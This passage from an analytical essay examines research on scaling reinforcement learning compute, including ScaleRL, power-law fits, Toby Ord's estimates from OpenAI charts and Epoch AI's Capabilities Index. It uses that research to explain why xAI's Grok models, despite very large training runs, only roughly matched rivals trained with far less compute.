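| Longer attempts, up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
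| More attempts per update | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |
| Trained on mathematics and code: mathematics | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |
| Trained on mathematics and code: code | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 |

Allowing longer attempts or using more of them per update slows training at first, with the midpoint coming four times later, but eventually produces a better model. In an experiment that stopped at 3,000 GPU-hours, the worse setting would therefore have looked better. The larger model has by far the highest ceiling, and it overtook the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This matters for Grok 4, which is much larger than either.

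### Larger models and more attempts

Model size is the subject of Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems and repeated each configuration three times. Their measure is the share of 500 held-back problems that a model gets wrong, and they found that it follows a power law:

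log(error rate) = −k × log(compute) + constant

A larger k means faster learning. If k were 0.1, ten times more compute would cut errors by 21 percent, so an error rate of 40 percent would fall to about 32 percent. The constant and k both depend on the size of the model. Bigger models learned faster, but the advantage shrank above 32 billion parameters. With equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model initially outperformed the 72-billion one because it could complete more training steps.

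This formula has no ceiling below a perfect score, which seems to contradict ScaleRL. The likely explanation is that Tan and colleagues' runs, which used up to roughly 1e20 FLOP, ended before their curves began to flatten, and the middle of an S-curve looks much like a power law.

Two of their other findings bear on the limits of reinforcement learning. First, reusing the same problems up to 25 times did almost no harm when the total amount of training stayed the same, so a shortage of new problems need not stop a run immediately. At 100 repetitions, the model overfitted, meaning that it got better at the practice problems but worse at new ones. Second, training on mathematics hardly helped with anything else. The models improved a little on code and science questions, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. Training on many fields, as xAI says it did for Grok 4, is the obvious remedy,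 but this study doesn't test it.

A developer also has to decide how to spend the compute within a run. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured compute in attempts:

total attempts = problems per step × attempts per problem × number of steps

The experiments varied these three quantities on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using about 120,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. As the compute budget grows, it helps to make more attempts at each problem as well as to train for longer. Runs with many attempts per problem start slowly but overtake runs with few, which improve quickly and then level off. One reason is that training on one problem can make the model worse at another, and extra attempts spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

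The best number of attempts eventually stops growing. On fairly easy problems, it levelled off at 512, and going as high as 2,048 brought no gain. On hard problems, it levelled off sooner, since a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. With only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the limit fell from 512 to 256. Two runs with the same compute can therefore reach different scores just because one developer divided the attempts better. xAI hasn't said how it divided the attempts when training Grok 4.

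### How the two training stages interact

Khatri and colleagues kept the pretrained model fixed within each experiment. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which was feasible because the experiments used chess. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles with a single correct line of play.

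Models with a lower loss after pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster. The researchers found a similar pattern in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model. If this holds for large models, part of Grok 4's gain from reinforcement learning depended on the large pretraining run before it, and the returns from the two stages can't be estimated separately and added together.

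Shen and colleagues also calculated what share of a fixed compute budget should go to reinforcement learning. The best share rose with the budget, from about 20 percent of total FLOP for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 percent for a 680-million-parameter model. The 50 percent share that xAI's slide suggests for Grok 4 would be well above that range. But if the slide referred to chip time, reinforcement learning made up only 17 to 25 percent of Grok 4's FLOP, close to the calculated shares. Neither comparison shows whether xAI chose well, because the chess experiments used at most 1e21 FLOP and the best share was still rising at that budget.

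Researchers also disagree about what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model. It may only make the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find in many attempts, in which case pretraining largely determines which problems it can solve. This was the pattern in the chess models on easy puzzles. On hard ones, training sometimes led the models to correct moves they had almost never chosen, but it also made wrong moves more likely. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) reports mixed results for models of 12 and 14 billion parameters. The trained model usually did better than the original with one attempt but worse with 1,024. On a planning task that a Qwen model rarely solved, however, training it on mathematics raised its success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024.

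The same study shows why extrapolation is risky. The researchers fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of two training runs: the S-curve, and a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which never levels off. Both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics. A smooth rise like the one xAI reports for Grok 4 is therefore compatible with both formulas, which give very different predictions for the next tenfold increase in compute.

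### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

These experiments are small, so curves from a leading developer would help. OpenAI has published a few for its reasoning models, and the philosopher Toby Ord used them in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) to argue that reinforcement learning turns compute into capability very inefficiently.

Ord starts with two charts from the launch of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against test-time compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord reads both as logarithmic and covering a hundredfold increase. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33 to 66 percent with more reinforcement learning and from about 20 to 80 percent with more test-time compute. A tenfold increase therefore added about 16.5 points for reinforcement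 learning and 30 for test-time compute. Ord treats the reinforcement learning slope as half the other and concludes that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in test-time compute takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

His own readings give an answer closer to 4,000-fold, because gaining 60 points at 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute takes 3.6 such increases. A later chart of the training of o1 and its successor o3 supports the rounder number. It shows accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase, or 15.5 points per tenfold. At that rate, 60 points would take about 7,000 times more compute, which is good agreement for an estimate made by eye.

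Ord's next piece of evidence is weaker. The half-slope implies that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as three times as much test-time compute. Ord finds that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, which reportedly received ten times as much reinforcement learning, and that o3 needs about three times as many to match GPT-5. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received. Ord infers a tenfold increase from the pattern that the comparison is supposed to confirm, and GPT-5 may differ from o3 in other ways, including its pretraining.

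In his boldest step, Ord converts these results into GPT generations. Each generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. He cites two estimates that matching a hundredfold rise in training compute takes about 1,000 times more test-time compute. He doubles those three tenfold increases to six, so by his estimate one GPT-sized jump takes a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

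The multiplication is correct, but small errors in an exponent become large errors in the result. If the slopes differ by a factor of 1.8, as his readings of the o1 charts imply, the answer is about 280,000. If 300 times more test-time compute is enough to match the jump, the answer falls to roughly 30,000. The AIME charts can't be used to test the millionfold figure directly, because six tenfold increases at 15.5 points each would add 93 points, nearly the whole scale of the test. The evidence only narrows the answer to somewhere between tens of thousands and a million, and even that range assumes that the trends continue.

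### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

Ord's argument is much firmer on how much compute the scaling requires. While reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training, developers could multiply its compute by ten with little effect on the total. Raising it from 1 to 10 percent of pretraining compute increases the total by only 9 percent. Once the two stages use equal compute, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 9.2.

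Ord applies this to Grok 4, taking xAI's slide to mean that pretraining and reinforcement learning used equal compute. If the slide is accurate, the factor of 5.5 is right for chip time, which is what a company pays for, but it may be too high for FLOP. If reinforcement learning took as much chip time as pretraining but did only a third to a fifth as much arithmetic, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise total training FLOP by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3.

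He then says that another millionfold rise would take a million times the total training cost. By his own logic the figure should be 500,000, because half of the current total is pretraining, which wouldn't grow. The difference isn't important, because even 500,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of 310 GWh for training Grok 4 is about five years of the world's electricity generation at present rates. Nobody could train on that scale with current methods and chips. A GPT-sized jump would still be out of reach for now even if it took only 30,000 times more reinforcement learning.

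### Objections and replies

The axes have no numbers, as Ord acknowledges, but his conclusion depends on the ratio of the two slopes. That ratio would stay the same if both axes covered a thousandfold increase instead of a hundredfold one, and would change only if they covered different ranges. Longer answers could also make reinforcement learning look better than it is. Models often write more as training goes on, as Tan and colleagues saw with most of theirs, so some of the rise on the training chart may come from extra test-time compute.

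The evidence also comes almost entirely from one mathematics contest. Ord says he knows of no training curves from OpenAI for other tests. Other subjects might respond better, but there is little reason to expect it, because contest mathematics has checkable answers and is what developers train on most. In ScaleRL, the model approached its ceiling more slowly in code than in mathematics. At ten times the compute needed for half the possible gain in each subject, it had made 99 percent of that gain in mathematics and 92 percent in code.

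Better algorithms are a more serious objection, because a curve describes one method and developers keep changing theirs. The 32-bit fix in ScaleRL raised the ceiling by 9 points without requiring a longer run. xAI claims to have made Grok 4's training six times more efficient, which would add about 12 points on AIME at the slope Ord found. His figures therefore don't support his broadest conclusion, that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. But it would take almost eight successive sixfold improvements in efficiency to cancel a millionfold compute requirement.

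S-curves also differ by task. A model can be near its ceiling on one test and at the foot of the curve on a harder one, where the next tenfold increase in compute will help much more. Average progress over many tasks of different difficulty could therefore look steady long after AIME scores stop improving. This weakens the case for using the AIME slope to estimate how much compute improves performance in general. However, each S-curve eventually flattens, and after that more compute won't help unless the developer changes the model, the problems or the method.

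Finally, a fixed test may miss gains on long tasks. If a model completes each step of a task correctly 99 percent of the time, it has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error. At 99.5 percent, it has the same chance of finishing 138, so a gain of half a percentage point on a test of single steps doubles the length of task it can complete. Real models can notice and correct mistakes, so the relationship isn't this simple, but small gains in accuracy could still make much longer tasks possible. None of these experiments measured that effect. ScaleRL's attempts ended after at most about 32,000 tokens, and an attempt at a task that takes hours would use much more compute and might still yield only one score to learn from.

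Scores have kept rising since Ord wrote in October 2025. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, they rose from Grok 4's 16 percent to more than 90 percent in 2026. This doesn't refute Ord, who expected continued gains from test-time compute and perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Developers also don't disclose how much each contributed to the higher scores.

### What follows for Grok 4

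Grok 4's reinforcement learning run was far larger than any of these experiments. If xAI used about 216 million H100-hours, and a GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s, the run took about 850 times as much compute as the longest one in ScaleRL. Much of the difference probably comes from model size. If Grok 4 has around 470 billion active parameters, which is only a guess based on GPT-4's proportions, each token took about 60 times as much compute as in an 8-billion-parameter model. xAI would then have trained on perhaps 15 times as many tokens. That is a smaller extrapolation than 850-fold, but still well beyond the twofold or threefold forecasts that researchers have checked.

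The experiments make it likely that ten times more reinforcement learning improved Grok 4 in the fields it was trained on, provided that training remained stable. They also make large gains elsewhere less likely, unless xAI's wider range of problems produced them. But they don't establish how large the improvement should have been. In the worked example, the same tenfold increase added either 18 points or less than one point, depending on where on the curve it started, and nobody outside xAI knows where Grok 3 was on its curve. The ceiling is also hard to estimate, because it rises with the size of the model and xAI changed the problems and the tools between the two versions.

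For the same reason, Grok 4's small lead over its rivals isn't evidence that further reinforcement learning had stopped improving models. The lead would also be small if the training method was inefficient or if scores on the test were already close to the maximum.

The compute needed to continue scaling is easier to calculate. Ten times the reinforcement learning compute used for Grok 4 would be about 2.2 billion H100-hours, or 450 days on the 200,000 chips that trained it. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, could complete that training in 60 days. Another tenfold increase would take 600 days there.

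## Why models trained with less compute scored as well

Grok 3 and Grok 4 were among the best models of their time, but models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of their compute scored about as well. A single test can't establish this, because models rank differently on different tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts the results of many tests on one scale.

### How the index works

The index combines 37 benchmarks. It assumes that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and that a model's expected score follows an S-curve:

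expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI fits every model's capability and every benchmark's curve together. The overlapping results show which benchmarks are hard, so nobody has to decide that in advance. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. Models with capabilities of 140 and 145 would score 50 and 73 percent, while models at 165 and 170 would score 99.3 and 99.8 percent. Both pairs are five capability points apart, but the benchmark can reliably distinguish only the first pair.

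Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. When the index came out, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and the scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds new data.

### The Groks and the record holders

In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, Grok 3 scores 139.1 and Grok 4 scores 146.9. Epoch AI's list of models that set a record on release has 23 entries, with separate series for models with and without reasoning. OpenAI made 14 of them, Google five and Anthropic four. xAI made none, although the overall lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

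Grok 4 came very close to the record as of July 2025, which was 147.5 by OpenAI's o3-pro, and the margins of error overlap. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's index, covering models up to December 2025, put Grok 4 slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3, and the September 2026 edition puts it slightly behind, so it's fair to call the two equal.

Grok 3's absence depends partly on how Epoch AI classifies it. In its index, Epoch AI dates the model to April 9, 2025, seven weeks after its launch, and treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. But the score seems to be for Grok 3 without reasoning, because the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 141.0 with reasoning set to high. If Epoch AI had used the launch date and classified Grok 3 as a model without reasoning, Grok 3 would have set the record for that series by more than three points. GPT-4.5, which came out ten days after Grok 3's launch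 and scored 137.6, would not have beaten it.

So xAI's large pretraining run probably produced the best model of its type, at least for a short time. But OpenAI's o1 was already better overall, having scored 142.7 in December 2024 by reasoning before it answered.

### What rivals spent

The table compares the two Groks with models released within about five months of them. The scores come from the September 2026 edition. The compute ranges for the Groks and GPT-4.5 are the estimates already discussed, and the other compute figures come from a table Epoch AI published with its index.

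| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3e26 to 4.6e26 | 139.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3e25 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4e25 to 2.7e26 | 137.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0e24 | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3.6e26 to 6e26 | 146.9 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8e24 | 144.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6e25 | 150.0 |
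| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2e24 | 146.5 |

The figures for the Chinese models are the most reliable, because DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the sizes of their models. Alibaba's Qwen model uses 22 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 36 trillion tokens takes about 4.8e24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours to train V3, the base model for R1. It used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. Grok 3's pretraining took an estimated 216 million GPU-hours, 77 times as many as V3.

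OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published their compute figures. Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 "Speculative", so that row deserves little weight. It is more confident in its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it labels "Likely".

Alibaba released Qwen3-235B Thinking 16 days after Grok 4. It scored only 2.1 points lower, though it was trained with roughly a hundredth of the compute. The record on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 2.1 points is less than two months of progress. DeepSeek-V3.2 almost equalled Grok 4 five months after Grok 4 came out. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, so that delay is fairly normal.

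The real difference may be larger than the index shows. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of openly released models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. A later developer can also copy methods that others discovered, or train on text written by their models, and its compute total doesn't include the compute used for that earlier work.

These comparisons show that training compute alone doesn't determine how models rank. But Grok 3 and Claude differ in training methods as well as compute, so comparing them doesn't show how much xAI gained from its extra compute. To measure that, xAI would have to train a second Grok 3 with the same methods and mix of data but a tenth of the compute. If the smaller model scored 132, the extra compute would have added seven points, regardless of Claude's score.

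### How reasoning can offset a tenfold difference

One change of method has been valued in units of compute. In mid-2025, Epoch AI asked how much more pretraining an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. It calls the answer the compute-equivalent gain and calculates it in three steps:

- Fit an S-curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of a family of ordinary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
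- Use the curve to find how much pretraining compute would produce the reasoning model's score.
- Divide that by the compute of the ordinary model from which the reasoning model probably came.

For o1 and GPT-4o, the result on the science test GPQA Diamond was about 9. Across several pairs of models and three tests, the central estimate was about 10, with values from 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than the non-reasoning models.

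By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3.3e25 FLOP was equivalent to about 3.3e26 FLOP of ordinary pretraining, slightly more than the lower estimate for Grok 3. An extra stage of training that uses little compute can therefore make up for a tenfold difference in training compute. This is consistent with the index, where Claude with reasoning scored 2.7 points higher than Grok 3, which was apparently tested without reasoning.

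The calculation isn't an independent test, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the models Epoch AI used to make the estimate, though using the GPT models led to a similar result. The gain also combines a factor of about 3 from training with another factor of about 3 from test-time compute, which the model uses to think longer when it answers. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens as it did without, so the extra compute needed for every answer offset some of what Anthropic saved in training.

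The gain also varies by task. Epoch AI based its calculation on tests of mathematics and science, where reasoning helps most. It found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, and reasoning did little for creative writing or for guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI couldn't repeat the calculation for Grok, because too few Grok models have both a compute estimate and test scores.

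DeepSeek's V3 scored 133.1 on the index, and R1, which added reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, scored 139.7. xAI gained 8.3 points between Grok 2 and Grok 3 with at least ten times the compute. DeepSeek gained 6.6 points with a much smaller increase in compute. The comparison is rough, and R1 also writes much longer answers than V3.

### Why Grok 4 wasn't further ahead

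This explanation works for Grok 3 but not for Grok 4, which reasons before answering and was probably trained with more reinforcement learning than any rival. Yet Grok 4 only matched o3, which Epoch AI believes used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If the estimates are right, Grok 4 used at least five times as much compute as o3, so something else must have offset the difference.

xAI may simply have learned less from each FLOP than its rivals. The company was only two years old, and it had put an unusually large share of its chips into single training runs. OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on work other than final runs, including the experiments that show which data and settings work best. Comparing final runs leaves out that investment. xAI's own claim of a sixfold efficiency gain for Grok 4 points the same way. If the gain was in learning per FLOP rather than in better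 use of the chips, Grok 3's 3e26 FLOP would have been worth only 5e25 with the newer method, not far above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's budget. xAI hasn't said which it was, so this evidence is circumstantial.

Better later training at rival companies is the same explanation, described from the rivals' side. It is plausible because, in the ScaleRL experiments, a single fix to the training method raised a model's final pass rate by nine points. A company with a good method could match a company that used a worse method and ten times as much reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't test this on Grok 4 because neither xAI nor OpenAI has published its method.

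Another possibility is that xAI deliberately made its models smaller than optimal for their training compute, so that they would be cheap to run. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, 3e26 FLOP would train a model with 1.6 trillion active parameters. If Grok 3 had about 470 billion, as GPT-4's ratio would suggest, it was 30 percent of that size. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, it would then have performed like a compute-optimal model trained with about 40 percent less compute.

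That is a substantial loss but much too small to explain the results. It would reduce Grok 3's effective budget to 1.8e26 FLOP, still over five times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Rivals had the same reason to keep their models small, and most of them had more users to serve. Musk's figure of 3 trillion total parameters also makes Grok 3 larger than GPT-4 reportedly was.

A shortage of good training data is harder to assess. Epoch AI wrote that there wasn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4, which suggests that Grok 4 hadn't reached the limit. Quality could have been a problem sooner. With 470 billion active parameters, Grok 3 would have needed over 100 trillion tokens to use 3e26 FLOP, about three times as many as the Qwen model. If xAI filled part of that total with repeated or poor text, the extra compute improved the model less. The company seems to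 have seen room to improve its data. Republic World's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5 Ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Debut* reports that it emphasised filtering, removing duplicates and scoring data quality for Grok 4.5. A shortage of good data is the most plausible remaining explanation, but there is no direct evidence about the data used to train Grok 3 or Grok 4.

Some of the tests may have been too easy to show the difference. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years, which may be why Grok 3 led by less than a point on some tests at its launch. But this can't explain the index scores, because the index still had room for higher scores: GPT-5 scored three points above Grok 4 a month later. Nor can it explain why Grok 4 scored below the smaller o4-mini on FrontierMath, where every model was far from the ceiling.

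A related but stronger complaint is that most benchmarks use questions with short, checkable answers, which suit reasoning models especially well. A larger pretraining run may mainly improve abilities that count for less in the index, such as remembering obscure facts.

The remaining explanation is diminishing returns to compute, which the Chinchilla formula predicts. Diminishing returns can explain why ten times more compute gave only a small advantage, but the Groks should still have been ahead if their methods and data were as good as their rivals'. They do make the other explanations more plausible. If a tenfold increase in compute brings only a modest gain, a rival can match it with a modest improvement in method.

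### The later Groks

xAI has released several more models since Grok 4. They are a further test, because the company's supply of chips kept growing. The table compares their scores on the September 2026 edition of the index with the record at the time.

| Model | Released | Index | Record at the time | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 147.5 (o3-pro) | 1 |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | 156.2 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 4 |
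| Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 149.2 | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 9 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 9 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 6 |

No later Grok has come as close to the record as Grok 4 did. But xAI doesn't seem to have used its new capacity for larger models, so this may not mean that building the largest data centres no longer helps. Musk reportedly described Grok 4.20 as "just 0.5T", meaning half a trillion parameters, a sixth of the size he gave for Grok 4. MindStudio's *xAI's Grok Roadmap* (2026) reports that in May he planned a Grok 4.4 with one trillion parameters, while seven models were training on Colossus 2 at once.

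If Musk's figures are right, Grok 4.20 is the best evidence that xAI's methods had been holding the company back. It is much smaller than Grok 4 but scored five points higher seven months later. Its training compute is unknown, though, and a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains for long enough. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about model size than about training compute.

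The company said it used "tens of thousands" of GB300s, the successor to the GB200, to train Grok 4.5. If each is worth at least 2.5 H100s, like the GB200, 40,000 of them would equal at least the 100,000 H100s used for Grok 3. The company didn't say how long training took. The later training also changed, because the company worked with Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX was buying. Grok 4.5's price of $6 per million output tokens, compared with $15 for Grok 4, suggests that running the model cheaply had become a priority.

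Ranking AI developers by the size of their data centres would give the wrong order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 was trained on the same capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google, and that SpaceX may have to choose between its own models and its tenants. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reports AI revenue of $7.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, mostly from renting out computing capacity, while Grok still trailed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Musk has called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*.

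How far Grok trails depends on the measure. Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On Epoch AI's index, Grok 4.6 was five points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. It also trailed on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive games, scoring 2.1 percent compared with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.

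Grok 4.7 followed on September 21. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes improvements for long tasks. Artificial Analysis gave the model 46 that month, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. The firm had revised its index in the meantime, so the fall from 61 to 46 doesn't mean that Grok got worse, but the 12-point gap to the leader is a fair comparison.

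Grok 5 was supposed to show what xAI could do with much more compute. In November 2025, Musk told investors that it would have 6 trillion parameters and be the smartest AI in the world "by a significant margin", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. By May 2026, he listed it at 10 trillion parameters on his roadmap. He had promised it for the first three months of 2026, but in June the Swedish news site Omni noted in *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* that xAI had delayed it several times. R&D World suggested, based partly on leaked specifications, that the training of Grok 5 could mark the peak of the "naïve scaling" era. The delays alone don't support that argument, since faulty hardware, missing power or a change of plan can delay very large training runs.

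*What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Musk still planned to release Grok 5 before the end of the year. A SpaceX filing names Colossus 2 as the training site. Musk said the model would also learn from about 25 years of SpaceX's own data, so if it scores much higher than Grok 4, the extra compute will again be only one possible reason.
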